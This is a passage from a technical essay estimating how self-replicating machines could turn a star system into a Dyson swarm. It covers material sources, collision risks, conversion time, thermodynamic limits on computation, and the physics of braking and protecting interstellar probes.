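Moving the swarm closer to the Sun also saves material. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) places a swarm at ten times the Sun's radius, where a sphere has 1/69 of the area it would have at Mercury's orbit. A flat plate there would reach about 1,500 kelvin, so its electronics would need to survive conditions nearly as bad as those on an overheated Mercury.

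### Asteroids, giant planets and the Sun

The table uses Harry's inventory of the solar system but corrects two figures. Harry rounds Jupiter's mass down to 10²⁷ kilograms. Harry also gives the energy needed to escape from the Sun as 20,000 megajoules per kilogram, but the Sun's escape speed of 618 kilometres a second implies about 190,000.

| Source | Mass (kg) | Energy to escape its gravity (MJ/kg) | Main contents |
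|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2 × 10²¹ | about 0 | Metal and rock |
| Jupiter's moons | 4 × 10²³ | about 3 | Rock and ice |
| Mercury | 3 × 10²³ | 9 | Metal and rock |
| Jupiter | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1,800 | Hydrogen and helium |
| Sun | 2 × 10³⁰ | 190,000 | Hydrogen and helium |

Asteroids avoid most of the heat problem. They are small and far apart, so each mining site can radiate freely, and lifting material off them takes almost no energy. If half the belt's material were usable, it would supply a full swarm of the collectors that weigh 28 grams per square metre. At the Mercury model's 3.92 kilograms per square metre, it would cover only 0.7 per cent of the sphere, but would still intercept over a hundred billion times the power humanity uses.

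The table leaves out the energy needed for transport. An asteroid in the middle of the belt moves around the Sun at 18 kilometres a second, and slowing a piece of it enough to fall to Mercury's orbit takes about 41 megajoules per kilogram, over four times the energy needed to leave Mercury. The piece then has to slow down again on arrival. Thin collectors could avoid using this energy by acting as solar sails. With a reflective surface, the 28-gram version could spiral inward on sunlight alone in about 11 years.

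Sunlight in the asteroid belt is 49 times weaker than at Mercury, but it is continuous. At about 190 watts per square metre, it roughly matches the average that the ground on Earth receives over day and night. An industry in the belt could therefore power its early doublings with local sunlight and send collectors closer to the Sun later.

Jupiter's moons hold more material than Mercury and have weak gravity, but escaping Jupiter's gravity from the orbit of Ganymede, its largest moon, takes about another 60 megajoules per kilogram. The moons are therefore better suited to building things that stay near Jupiter. The giant planets themselves are mostly fuel. Harry counts 3.8 × 10²⁶ kilograms of usable hydrogen and helium in them, enough for 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules of fusion energy, or four million years of the Sun's output. Taking Jupiter apart would take at least 170 years of that output, so it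 isn't a sensible way to begin.

Star lifting means removing matter from the star itself. In the version Harry describes, a swarm concentrates part of the Sun's light on a small region of its surface until particles there move fast enough to escape. Harry uses a rate of 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, which Scoggins and Kipping proposed as the best for extending the Sun's life. This would take about 1 per cent of the Sun's power, an estimate that allows for heavy losses, since the theoretical minimum is 0.08 per cent.

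Star lifting supplies building material very slowly. Only a little over 1 per cent of the Sun is heavier than helium, so collecting Mercury's mass in such elements would take nearly half a million years. Star lifting is useful for prolonging the star's life, because a lighter star burns its fuel more slowly. In Harry's simulation, the Sun's main hydrogen-burning phase ends 5.1 billion years from now instead of 4.7 billion, and Earth stays in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. Star lifting can't speed up the first conversion of a star system, because a swarm must already be in place to power it.

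### Why the swarm needs steering

Armstrong and Sandberg mention that collectors need careful coordination to avoid colliding, but don't consider this a major difficulty. Lacki shows how quickly a swarm would fail without it. If the orbits are random, the average time before a collector hits another is roughly

orbital period / (2π × share of the sky covered)

For a full swarm at Mercury's distance, where an orbit takes 88 days, that is 14 days, but the swarm would be destroyed much sooner. Collectors built like today's satellites break up at impact speeds of about 0.3 kilometres a second, and at Mercury's distance they orbit at 48 kilometres a second. Each collision produces fragments that damage other collectors and release more fragments. Lacki's simulations of this chain reaction, called a collisional cascade, give a formula under which such a swarm would be destroyed in about six hours.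 Stronger materials would help only to a limited extent, since Lacki estimates that no chemically bonded solid could survive impacts much above 11 kilometres a second.

Arranging the orbits carefully can't completely remove the danger of collisions. Collectors have to cover every direction around the star, and any two circular orbits of the same size cross twice. Lacki's best arrangement puts each ring of collectors at a slightly different distance and tilts it only slightly relative to its neighbours, so that nearby collectors move almost in parallel. But this leaves most of the space empty, and the planets gradually disturb the rings. Jupiter's gravity would make steeply tilted circular orbits long and narrow, sending their collectors into other rings. At Earth's distance from the Sun, this would destroy an abandoned swarm within a few hundred thousand years. In systems with two stars close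 together, it could take only millennia.

A maintained swarm can steer its collectors with sunlight, without using fuel. Sunlight can change the speed of a 3.92-kilogram collector by up to 240 metres a second every year, far more than is needed to counter Jupiter's pull. Reliability is the harder problem, because in a tightly packed swarm other machines must catch or avoid a dead collector within about two weeks. Lacki suggests that self-replicating tenders could do this work and recycle the wreckage, although they would need some fresh material because sunlight would blow the finest dust out of the system.

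Covering less of the sky makes collisions much rarer. At 1 per cent coverage, the average time to a collision at Mercury's distance rises from two weeks to nearly four years. Collisions happen sooner around red dwarfs than around the Sun, because collectors have to orbit closer in to receive the same light. In Lacki's example of a star with a thousandth of the Sun's brightness, the collision time for a full random swarm is about 18 hours, and the cascade takes about ten minutes.

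### How long conversion takes

Conversion ends when the system can launch its own probes, which doesn't require a complete swarm. One per cent of a full swarm around the Sun, at one-third efficiency, would supply 1.3 × 10²⁴ watts, about 60 billion times what humanity uses and ample for launching probes. Even with the heavy collectors of the Mercury model, building this partial swarm would take only 1 per cent of the planet. A 90 per cent efficient launcher could lift that material in 25 years at 1,000 kelvin. Heat therefore delays full power much more than it delays the first launch.

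One per cent of a swarm of 28-gram collectors weighs 1.2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms. A 443-ton seed, like the one in Freitas's design, needs 45 doublings to reach that mass.

| Doubling time | Time for 45 doublings | With start-up, transport and launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15 years | about 25 years |
| 1 year | 45 years | about 65 years |
| 18 months | 67 years | about 100 years |
| 52 years (Freitas's seed) | 2,300 years | about 2,400 years |

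The last column adds a guess for startup and travel time: 10 to 30 years in the first three rows, and more in the last. The first chips made from local rock may take a decade or two, and collectors take about another decade to sail inward from an asteroid belt, although some of this time overlaps with the doublings.

A reasonable range for conversion time is therefore 25 to 100 years, which includes the reference case's 50 years, if replicators work about as well as a fully automated version of today's industry. If machines copy themselves as slowly as Freitas's, or have to take apart a whole planet before they can launch anything, conversion takes a few thousand years. Around a red dwarf with a thousandth of the Sun's light, a swarm with the same coverage and the same light per square metre has a thousandth of the area. It needs ten fewer doublings to build, but supplies a thousandth of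 the power.

The doubling time matters most because it multiplies everything else. A hundredfold error in the estimated weight of the collectors adds or removes fewer than seven doublings, or less than seven years if the machines double annually. Increasing the doubling time from 4 months to 18 adds more than 50 years.

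## How much computation a converted star system yields

A full Dyson swarm gives its computers a fixed supply of power, so how much they can compute depends on how much energy each step needs. Physics sets a minimum energy for one kind of step, erasing information. The Sun's output is enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second by computers at room temperature. Colder computers could manage up to eighty times as many, though they would need far more material. Computers that rarely erase anything could compute much more still, if anyone can build them.

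### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gives the reason. The laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the erased information has to go somewhere. If it doesn't move to another part of the memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

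At 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The star in the reference case therefore allows

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second

This is an upper limit for machines that erase bits, and real ones would fall well short of it. If only a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the figure drops to 4 × 10⁴⁶. Thermal noise lowers it more, because it flips a switch that holds an energy E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), so a switch that holds only kT ln 2 is wrong about half the time. Reducing the error rate to one in 10²⁰ uses 46 kT, or 66 times the minimum, unless the circuit can recover most of that energy after each step.

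Today's computers are much further from Landauer's limit. The astronomer Greg Laughlin found in *Bit operations* that supercomputers became about 1,000 times more efficient in twenty years and would reach the limit in another fifty at that rate, which implies that they use about 30 million times the minimum energy per operation. *Energetics of the brain and AI* uses a faster rate, at which energy per operation halves every 1.57 years and the same gap would close in about 39 years. Even at today's efficiency, a full swarm could perform 4 × 10³⁹ bit operations a second, compared with Laughlin's estimate of around 10²² for the whole Earth.

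### Erasures, operations and brains

Estimates of the human brain's computation usually count floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. In a 2020 report for what is now Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ of these operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match a brain, and that more than 10²¹ a second was unlikely to be necessary.

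Dividing 10⁴⁷ by 10¹⁵ gives 10³² brains, but the first number counts bit erasures and the second counts floating-point operations. An AND gate turns two bits into one and loses about 1.2 bits of information if all inputs are equally likely, while a NOT gate loses none because its input can be recovered from its output. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes thousands of gates, so one floating-point operation on conventional hardware might erase 10,000 bits. At that rate, the star supports about 10²⁸ brains using Carlsmith's central figure and 10²² using his upper one.

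A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. The star's output would power 2 × 10²⁵ brains, so the larger estimate of 10²⁸ assumes that a computer can do a brain's work on about 0.03 watts, 700 times less than the brain uses.

Landauer's approach, which counts bit erasures, gives only a lower bound on the energy a calculation needs. Scientific American's *Why Do Computers Use So Much Energy?* describes newer work that calculates the thermodynamic energy requirement of whole circuits exactly.

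### Running colder

An erasure at 30 kelvin costs a tenth as much as one at 300, so the same star could pay for 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ a second. But the computers still have to get rid of all the star's power as heat, and a surface at 30 kelvin radiates 10,000 times less per square metre. If a complete swarm radiates only outward, its radius is

R = √(L / 4πσT⁴)

where L is the star's output and σ is the constant in the Stefan-Boltzmann law. This gives 1.72 astronomical units (au) at 300 kelvin, where 1 au is the distance from Earth to the Sun. At 30 kelvin it gives 172 au, almost six times as far out as Neptune. With collectors of 28 grams per square metre, the warm swarm weighs 2.3 × 10²² kilograms, or 7 per cent of Mercury. The cold one weighs as much as 39 Earths, about twenty times all the rocky planets together.

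*Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) uses a slightly different formula, which puts the 300-kelvin distance at 0.86 au. It describes an isolated body, which can radiate in every direction, but a panel in a complete swarm has other warm panels facing its inner side. Applying this formula to a complete swarm gives half the correct radius and a quarter of the correct mass.

Only colder radiators lower the minimum energy per erasure, because refrigerating the chip takes at least as much energy as it saves. Suppose a chip runs at 30 kelvin inside a machine whose radiators are at 300 kelvin. An ideal refrigerator has to do nine joules of work to remove each joule of heat from the chip, so an erasure takes ten times the 30-kelvin minimum in total, the same as it would at 300 kelvin.

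The computers can't get colder than their surroundings. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, and starlight raises the practical minimum within the galaxy to 3.5 or 4 kelvin, according to Garrett. A builder can therefore gain at most a factor of about 80 over running at 300 kelvin, unless it waits for the universe to cool.

Low temperatures also allow superconducting wiring, which carries current without loss. Magnesium diboride, for example, superconducts below 39 kelvin. But boron makes up only about one part per million of primitive meteorites. If boron made up a thousandth of the cold swarm's mass, the builders would have to process more than a hundred Jupiters' worth of rock. They would do better to choose a design that doesn't need it, as with the lead in Freitas's factory.

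### The best use of a given mass

The astronomer Jason Wright worked out what a swarm of any size could compute at best. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, gives the maximum rate as

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

where T* is the temperature of the star's surface. The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of the starlight that any engine could turn into work. The factor of 4/3 comes from the entropy of thermal radiation, which carries away a third more disorder per joule than ordinary heat flow at the same temperature. At 300 kelvin the two corrections together raise the estimate from 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

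A civilisation with only a little material can compute the most by placing it as close to the star as the hardware can survive. A panel moved to half its distance from the star receives four times the light. Its absolute temperature also rises by 41 per cent, so erasing each bit takes 41 per cent more energy, but the panel still computes 2.8 times as much.

This stops working once the panels start to shade each other. Further material is then best used to make the swarm larger and cooler. The swarm's area grows as the inverse fourth power of its temperature and its computation rate as the inverse first power, so the rate rises with the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the mass therefore raises the rate by 19 per cent, and it takes sixteen times the mass to double the rate.

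If a swarm's panels follow random orbits, some shading between them is worth accepting. Wright finds that such a swarm computes best at about 70 per cent of the radius of a closed shell with the same total area. The panels then have about twice the area needed to enclose the star at that distance, but 14 per cent of the light still passes between them.

Garrett disagrees with Wright about which resource is scarce. A civilisation with plenty of matter that wants the most computation per joule should run its computers cold, and the outer parts of a planetary system contain many small icy bodies with negligible gravity. Garrett proposes a sparse halo of thin film there to catch a small share of the starlight. A halo at 12 kelvin that used a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would weigh 8 × 10²² kilograms, slightly more than the Kuiper belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune.

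This halo could perform 3.3 × 10⁴⁴ erasures a second. A complete 300-kelvin swarm of the same film, at 5 grams per square metre, could perform 400 times as many with a nineteenth of the material. The halo performs more erasures per joule it captures, but 99.99 per cent of the star's light escapes unused. Garrett's argument is much stronger for a civilisation running on stored fuel, because the energy it saves remains available for later use. It makes sense for a civilisation running on starlight to capture nearly all of the light before cooling down.

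### Matrioshka brains

The futurist Robert Bradbury proposed using the same starlight several times. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) describes computers built as nested shells around a star, named after Russian dolls. In a mailing list post, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, he explained that each shell radiates only outward and its waste heat powers the next one. The shells get larger and cooler with distance from the star, until the last is barely warmer than empty space.

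The design replaced an earlier idea, a solid computer the size of Jupiter. *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) pointed out that such an object couldn't use a star's full power without melting. A body of Jupiter's size would need a surface temperature of about 18,000 kelvin to radiate the Sun's whole output. A solid body would also waste most of its energy pumping coolant through its interior.

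It seems obvious that reusing heat should give more computation, but at Landauer's limit Wright finds that it gives none. Take an inner shell at temperature T₁ and an outer one at T₂. Apart from a common factor, their computing rates add up to

(1/T₁ − 1/T*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T*

T₁ cancels out, so the inner shell adds nothing to the total computation. With shells at 300 and 30 kelvin, the inner one does about a tenth of the computing and the outer one does the rest. A single shell at 30 kelvin could do all of it. If the engines that turn light into power are less than ideal, adding the inner shell lowers the total.

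The answer changes for computers that use far more energy per operation than the limit. If an operation uses a fixed amount of energy at any temperature, as is roughly true of today's chips, each extra shell lets the same energy do more work on its way out. Five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin could together do 3.6 joules of work for each joule the star emits, and an unlimited number of shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin could do 5.4. Energy is still conserved, because the last shell radiates exactly as much as the star supplies.

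Most of the gain is not worth the material it requires. With 28-gram collectors, the 10-kelvin shell alone would have the mass of ten Jupiters. But adding a 1,000-kelvin shell inside a 300-kelvin one raises the work done by about 60 per cent and the total mass by less than 1 per cent, if something useful can run at 1,000 kelvin. Bradbury's nested design therefore suits crude computers better than perfect ones, and two or three shells are probably enough even for crude computers.

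### How much computing fits into matter

Lloyd's limit on computing speed comes from quantum mechanics, which allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, 4,000 times the number of bit erasures the Sun's output could power each second at 300 kelvin.

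Multiplying this figure by the mass of a planet would not give a realistic estimate, because the matter in Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" has been turned into radiation at about 600 million kelvin. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors from a single kilogram would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the Sun's entire output. Ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could reach about 10⁴⁰ operations per kilogram per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity's effect on clocks lowers Lloyd's limits by a factor of a thousand for parallel work and a billion for work done one step at a time, but lowers the figure for ordinary matter only from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁹.

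A converted star system has more than enough matter for its processors. At 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, 13,000 tons of hardware could perform 10⁴⁷ operations per second. Nearly all of a swarm's mass is used to collect light and shed heat.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can avoid it. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to return its working memory to the starting state. It recovers the energy it uses for each step. This method needs extra memory and about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation.

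Errors still cost energy, because the computer has to correct them, and that means erasing bits. If a reversible computer at 300 kelvin made one error in ten billion operations, and had no other losses, a star could support

1.3 × 10⁴⁷ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 10⁵⁷ operations a second

Hardware at Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter would need a mass of only about 10¹⁷ kilograms to keep up. The computing power available from the star would then depend almost entirely on the error rate, about which little is known.

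Engineers have built small reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones, but these circuits save the most when they run slowly. The figure of 10⁴⁷ is therefore a firm limit only on erasures. Estimates that present it as the most operations a star could support rely on the assumption, usually unstated, that reversible computing never works at scale.

### One mind or many

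Light takes 29 minutes to cross the 300-kelvin swarm and two days to cross the 30-kelvin one. Lloyd compares the time a signal takes to cross a computer with the time the computer takes to perform one step. The ratio is perhaps ten for a human brain, since signals cross it in hundredths of a second and neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. If chips in the 300-kelvin swarm perform a billion steps a second, each performs 1.7 trillion steps before a signal from the far side arrives.

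A swarm can still work as a single computer on problems that divide into independent parts, but not as a single quick mind. Bradbury accepted that a larger brain thinks more slowly and that further growth brings diminishing returns.

A quick mind whose parts must all be within a tenth of a light-second of each other can be no more than 30,000 kilometres across. A circular patch of that size on the 300-kelvin swarm receives 3 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 16,000 times the power humanity uses. That is enough for 10³⁸ bit erasures a second. The whole swarm has room for about a billion such patches.

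Each machine computes much more slowly when it is colder. The heat that a square metre can radiate falls with the fourth power of the temperature, while the energy needed to erase a bit falls only in proportion to the temperature, so the computation per square metre falls with the cube. At 30 kelvin the same patch performs only 10³⁵ erasures a second. The cold swarm computes more in total, but any group of machines close enough to think quickly together has a thousandth of the capacity it would have in the warm swarm. A civilisation that wants fast individual minds therefore has a reason to run its machines warm, even if it has enough matter to build a cold swarm.

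Communication delays between stars are unavoidable. In the ten years it takes to exchange a question and an answer over 5 light-years, a converted system can carry out 4 × 10⁵⁵ erasures. Machines that began as identical copies would have time for more thinking than humanity has ever done before one received a reply from the other. Many systems may share goals, and may even act alike, but the delay prevents them from sharing a train of thought.

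### Computing in the winds of old stars

Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) reports that Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues calculated that, with exponential growth, computing on Earth would use as much power as all the sunlight reaching the planet in about a century. Their working paper proposes using stars near the end of their lives, which swell up and blow off thick winds of carbon and silicate dust, because natural processes there would do most of the construction.

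Tiny machines in the wind would assemble this dust into computing parts that communicate by radio. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), the best design has a radius of 220 au, a temperature of 150 to 200 kelvin and roughly the mass of the Earth, and could perform at most 3 × 10⁵⁰ bit operations a second. The wind keeps carrying the cloud away, so the machines would have to rebuild it about every 300 years.

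That is about 2,300 times as much as the Sun could support at 300 kelvin. Nearly all of the difference comes from the star, since a cloud of that size and temperature radiates 1,000 to 3,000 times the Sun's power. But this phase of a star's life lasts only about 10,000 years, in which the cloud could perform about 10⁶² operations. A 300-kelvin swarm could make 2 × 10⁶⁴ erasures in the Sun's remaining 4.7 billion years of hydrogen burning. Dust clouds therefore matter little to an estimate of what a typical converted system yields, though they would suit a civilisation that needs a great deal of computing quickly and already has machines near the right star.

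### The results side by side

Except where it lists operations, the table gives erasures at Landauer's limit, without Wright's corrections or any losses. The masses, except those for Garrett's halo and the dust cloud, assume collectors of 28 grams per square metre. The row for today's chips uses Laughlin's estimate of their efficiency. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would run at about 630 kelvin, too hot for ordinary silicon, so builders who follow the Mercury model would have to put their computers farther out or find materials that tolerate the heat.

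| System | Power (W) | Temperature (K) | Mass (kg) | Computation per second | Limit that binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% swarm at Mercury's distance | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 530 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10⁴⁴ erasures | Collecting area |
| Full swarm at Mercury's distance | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 630 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10⁴⁶ erasures | Heat tolerance of the chips |
| Full swarm at 1.72 au | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 300 | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures | Landauer's limit |
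| The same, with today's chips | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 300 | 2.3 × 10²² | 4 × 10³⁹ operations | Chip efficiency |
| The same, with reversible computers | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 300 | 2.3 × 10²² | 10⁵⁷ operations | Error rate (assumed 1 in 10¹⁰) |
| One quick mind within it | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 | 2 × 10¹³ | 10³⁸ erasures | Light delay |
| Full swarm at 172 au | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 30 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ erasures | Building material |
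| Garrett's halo | 3.8 × 10²² | 12 | 8 × 10²² | 3 × 10⁴⁴ erasures | Share of the starlight caught |
| Full swarm, red dwarf with 0.1% of the Sun's light | 3.8 × 10²³ | 300 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ erasures | The star's output |
| Dust cloud around an old star | about 10³⁰ | 150–200 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ operations | The star's remaining 10,000 years |

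## Sending replicators to other stars and galaxies

A swarm that covers 1 per cent of the sky around a Sun-like star could launch a thousand 35-ton probes a second at half the speed of light. Stopping them is harder, because a probe has to carry whatever it brakes with, while the launcher can stay behind. Most estimates of this stage start from Armstrong and Sandberg, whose paper Kipping still cited in 2026 for the energetics of travel between galaxies. Their best-known result is that six hours of the Sun's output could send a 30-gram replicator to every galaxy within reach. With a 500-ton replicator, by their figures, the launches would take centuries or millennia.

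### From 30 grams to 500 tons

Armstrong and Sandberg get the upper figure of 500 tons by rounding up the 443-ton seed in Freitas's design. They consider it a safe maximum because the design assumed little new technology. Nobody knows, however, whether a 500-ton seed can hold everything a new industry needs.

The 30-gram figure comes from biology. A bacterium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram can copy itself, and an acorn weighing a gram grows into an oak that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine something like a centipede that lands on an asteroid, sets out its first solar collectors and draws minerals from the rock with roots. Memory adds little weight, since DNA stores about 10²¹ bits per gram. However, an acorn grows in soil, water and air and only has to make an oak. Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can start an industry on bare rock.

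A 30-gram replicator also needs 24 doublings to reach 443 tons, which adds 24 years to the conversion time if the machines double annually. Tiny machines may double faster, as bacteria do, but an estimate shouldn't combine the launch energy of a 30-gram replicator with the conversion time of a 443-ton one.

### Fuel for braking

A rocket brakes by throwing mass forwards. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed as

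Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

where u is the exhaust speed, m₀ the mass before braking and m₁ the mass after it. Solving for the launch mass gives

m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(Δv/c) / (u/c)]

The exhaust speed is in the exponent, so a small change in it has a huge effect. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate it from the share of the fuel's mass that each reaction turns into energy. They get 0.04c for fission, 0.084c for fusion and 0.57c for antimatter. A 30-gram replicator then needs these launch masses:

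| Speed before braking | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 31 tons | 20 kg | 79 g |
| 0.8c | 32 million tons | 13.6 tons | 208 g |
| 0.99c | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tons | 1.3 billion tons | 3.2 kg |

A fission probe designed to reach 0.99c would be more massive than Jupiter. The rest of the paper uses fission at 0.5c (35 tons), fusion at 0.8c (15 tons) and antimatter at 0.99c (5 kilograms), with the masses rounded up.

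A rocket that had to accelerate itself as well as slow down would be far heavier. Bailer-Jones explains in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) that doing both squares the ratio of starting mass to final mass. A fission probe that accelerated itself to 0.5c and then stopped would weigh 32 million tons, compared with 31 tons for one that only had to stop.

These exhaust speeds are optimistic. Bailer-Jones gives 0.033c for Daedalus, a fusion starship that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, and 0.017c for a rocket that expels the fragments of split atoms. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, on the other hand, uses 0.119c for fusion. For the same 30-gram replicator arriving at 0.8c, the choice makes this difference:

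| Fusion exhaust speed | Launch mass |
|---|---|
| 0.119c | 0.3 tons |
| 0.084c | 13.6 tons |
| 0.033c | 8.6 billion tons |

The mass of a fission-powered probe travelling at 0.5c is just as sensitive to exhaust speed, and with the fragment rocket's exhaust speed the probe weighs two billion tons. At 0.1c the problem nearly disappears, because even the Daedalus engine's exhaust speed would require a launch mass only 21 times the final mass.

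The engine is another weak point. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machinery makes up 5 per cent of the rocket and that the probe gradually uses it as propellant too, until only the replicator remains. A fission engine can't shrink that far, because a chain reaction needs several hundred grams of uranium-235 even in the best arrangement. Their probe is still moving at 0.14c when it is down to its last kilogram. The fragment rocket Bailer-Jones describes has a 110-ton engine.

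Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumption about fission may be their least conservative. They assume that the engine gets 90 per cent of the theoretical energy from its fuel. At 50 per cent, the probe would weigh 3,400 tons instead of 31.

Some of the fuel would decay during the journey. Half of any uranium-235 decays in 704 million years, and a probe travelling at 0.5c covers about 400 million light-years in that time. Only about one in a thousand of the galaxies targeted at this speed is that close. The fusion calculation uses tritium, half of which decays in 12 years. Helium-3 is a stable replacement that releases slightly more energy, and a magnetic nozzle can steer everything the reaction produces.

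### Braking against interstellar gas

A probe could avoid carrying fuel by using a magnetic sail to push against the thin gas between the stars. The sail is a huge superconducting loop whose field reflects the charged particles ahead of it. Armstrong and Sandberg left it out of their analysis to be conservative, but it could help a great deal.

*Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (Gros, 2017) calculates the paths of individual protons through a magnetic sail's field. To stop at Proxima Centauri from a tenth of the speed of light, a craft would need a total mass of about 1,500 tons. A craft travelling to the star TRAPPIST-1 at a three-hundredth of the speed of light would need only 1.5 tons, but would take 12,000 years to arrive. The required mass rises with the square of the speed, and falls if the interstellar gas is denser or the craft has more room to stop.

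A magnetic sail's braking force depends on the area of its loop, while the loop's mass depends on its circumference, so a loop that is too small can't stop itself. Under Gros's formula, a 30-gram replicator arriving at 0.5c and stopping within one light-year would need a loop of about 3,600 tons. A 500-ton replicator would need one of about 4,000 tons, for a total of 4,500. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, the 500-ton replicator would need a launch mass of 340,000 tons. Magnetic sails therefore suit heavy replicators better than light ones. These figures are rough because Gros's formula ignores relativity.

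Magnetic braking is slow because the force weakens as the probe slows down. Braking over the last light-year would take about 20 years, making the whole flight nearly 30 years, compared with 10 in the reference case. A probe arriving from another galaxy could take thousands of years to stop. If a 500-ton replicator brakes over 1,000 light-years, its magnetic loop needs to weigh only about 44 tons.

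The loop would also need shielding. At 0.5c, gas at the typical density Sandberg uses would heat a bare wire to about 340 kelvin, much too warm for today's superconductors.

Researchers also disagree about how well these sails work. Perakis and Hein (2016), in *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration*, calculated that a craft of 8.25 tons could stop from 0.05c in 29 years. It would brake first with a magnetic sail and then with an electric one, a set of long, positively charged wires that repel protons and work better at low speed. For the same gas density, Gros's formula gives hundreds of tons. Gros found that a loop reflects much less gas than earlier work had suggested, in one comparison less than a quarter as much. Until someone tests a sail at these speeds, estimates of a sail's mass should allow for at least a tenfold error.

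### Dust, heat and spare probes

A probe with frontal area A that travels a distance d through dust with ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume meets dAρ of them on average. The chance of meeting none is e^(−dAρ), so the number of probes needed for one to arrive on average is

R = exp(dAρ)

Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe that can survive an impact of 800,000 joules, about the energy of a grenade. A grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram delivers that much at 0.99c. For a probe with a frontal area of 1 square centimetre and a distance of 4.09 billion parsecs (misprinted in the paper as 4.09 megaparsecs), R is about 31.

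They round this up to 40 probes per galaxy to "guarantee" that one arrives. For the farthest galaxies, 40 probes give a 73 per cent chance that at least one arrives, and a 99 per cent chance would take 140 probes. At three quarters of the maximum distance, the chance with 40 probes is 96 per cent. For their slower probes, R is below 2, so they send two to each galaxy.

The assumed frontal area of one square centimetre is doubtful. Increasing it to ten would raise R from 31 to 7 × 10¹⁴. If the 5-kilogram antimatter probe consisted mostly of frozen hydrogen and antihydrogen, it would have to be nearly 600 metres long to be that thin. The 35-ton fission probe would be a uranium wire 18 kilometres long at the same width. Real probes would be wider and be hit more often, so they would have to survive larger impacts.

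Sandberg's later paper accounts for this by letting the tolerable impact grow with the probe's mass. Sandberg also warns that space may contain more heavy grains than the usual models include, and uses a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, about a tenth of a millimetre across, as a plausible hazard. The probe certainly fails if the impact carries enough energy to break all its chemical bonds, about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. This limits the 5-kilogram probe to 0.91c, or to 0.49c if a tenth of that energy is enough to wreck it. Even if it takes the full energy to destroy a probe, one would have to weigh at least 21 kilograms to survive such a grain at 0.99c.

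Interstellar gas also exposes a probe to heat and radiation. At 0.99c, it delivers about 1.2 million watts per square metre to the front of the probe, 850 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A one-metre cube would reach about 1,350 kelvin, but a metre-long rod with a front of 1 square centimetre would reach only about 490 kelvin. At 0.5c, the heating is less than twice the strength of sunlight at Earth. The space between galaxies is much emptier, so gas is a problem mainly at the start and end of an intergalactic flight.

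Simulations that Bailer-Jones cites suggest that a centimetre of graphite or quartz would stop all but the largest dust grains at speeds of 0.1c or less. Nobody has tested such a shield at these speeds, and the journey would wear much of it away.

### Where the six hours come from

Armstrong and Sandberg would launch the probes with coilguns, which accelerate an object with a series of magnets, or push them with lasers or particle beams. The barrel of a coilgun would have to be about

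L = (γ − 1)c² / a

long, where a is the acceleration and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 10,000 times Earth's gravity, roughly what an artillery shell withstands, reaching 0.8c takes a barrel four times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

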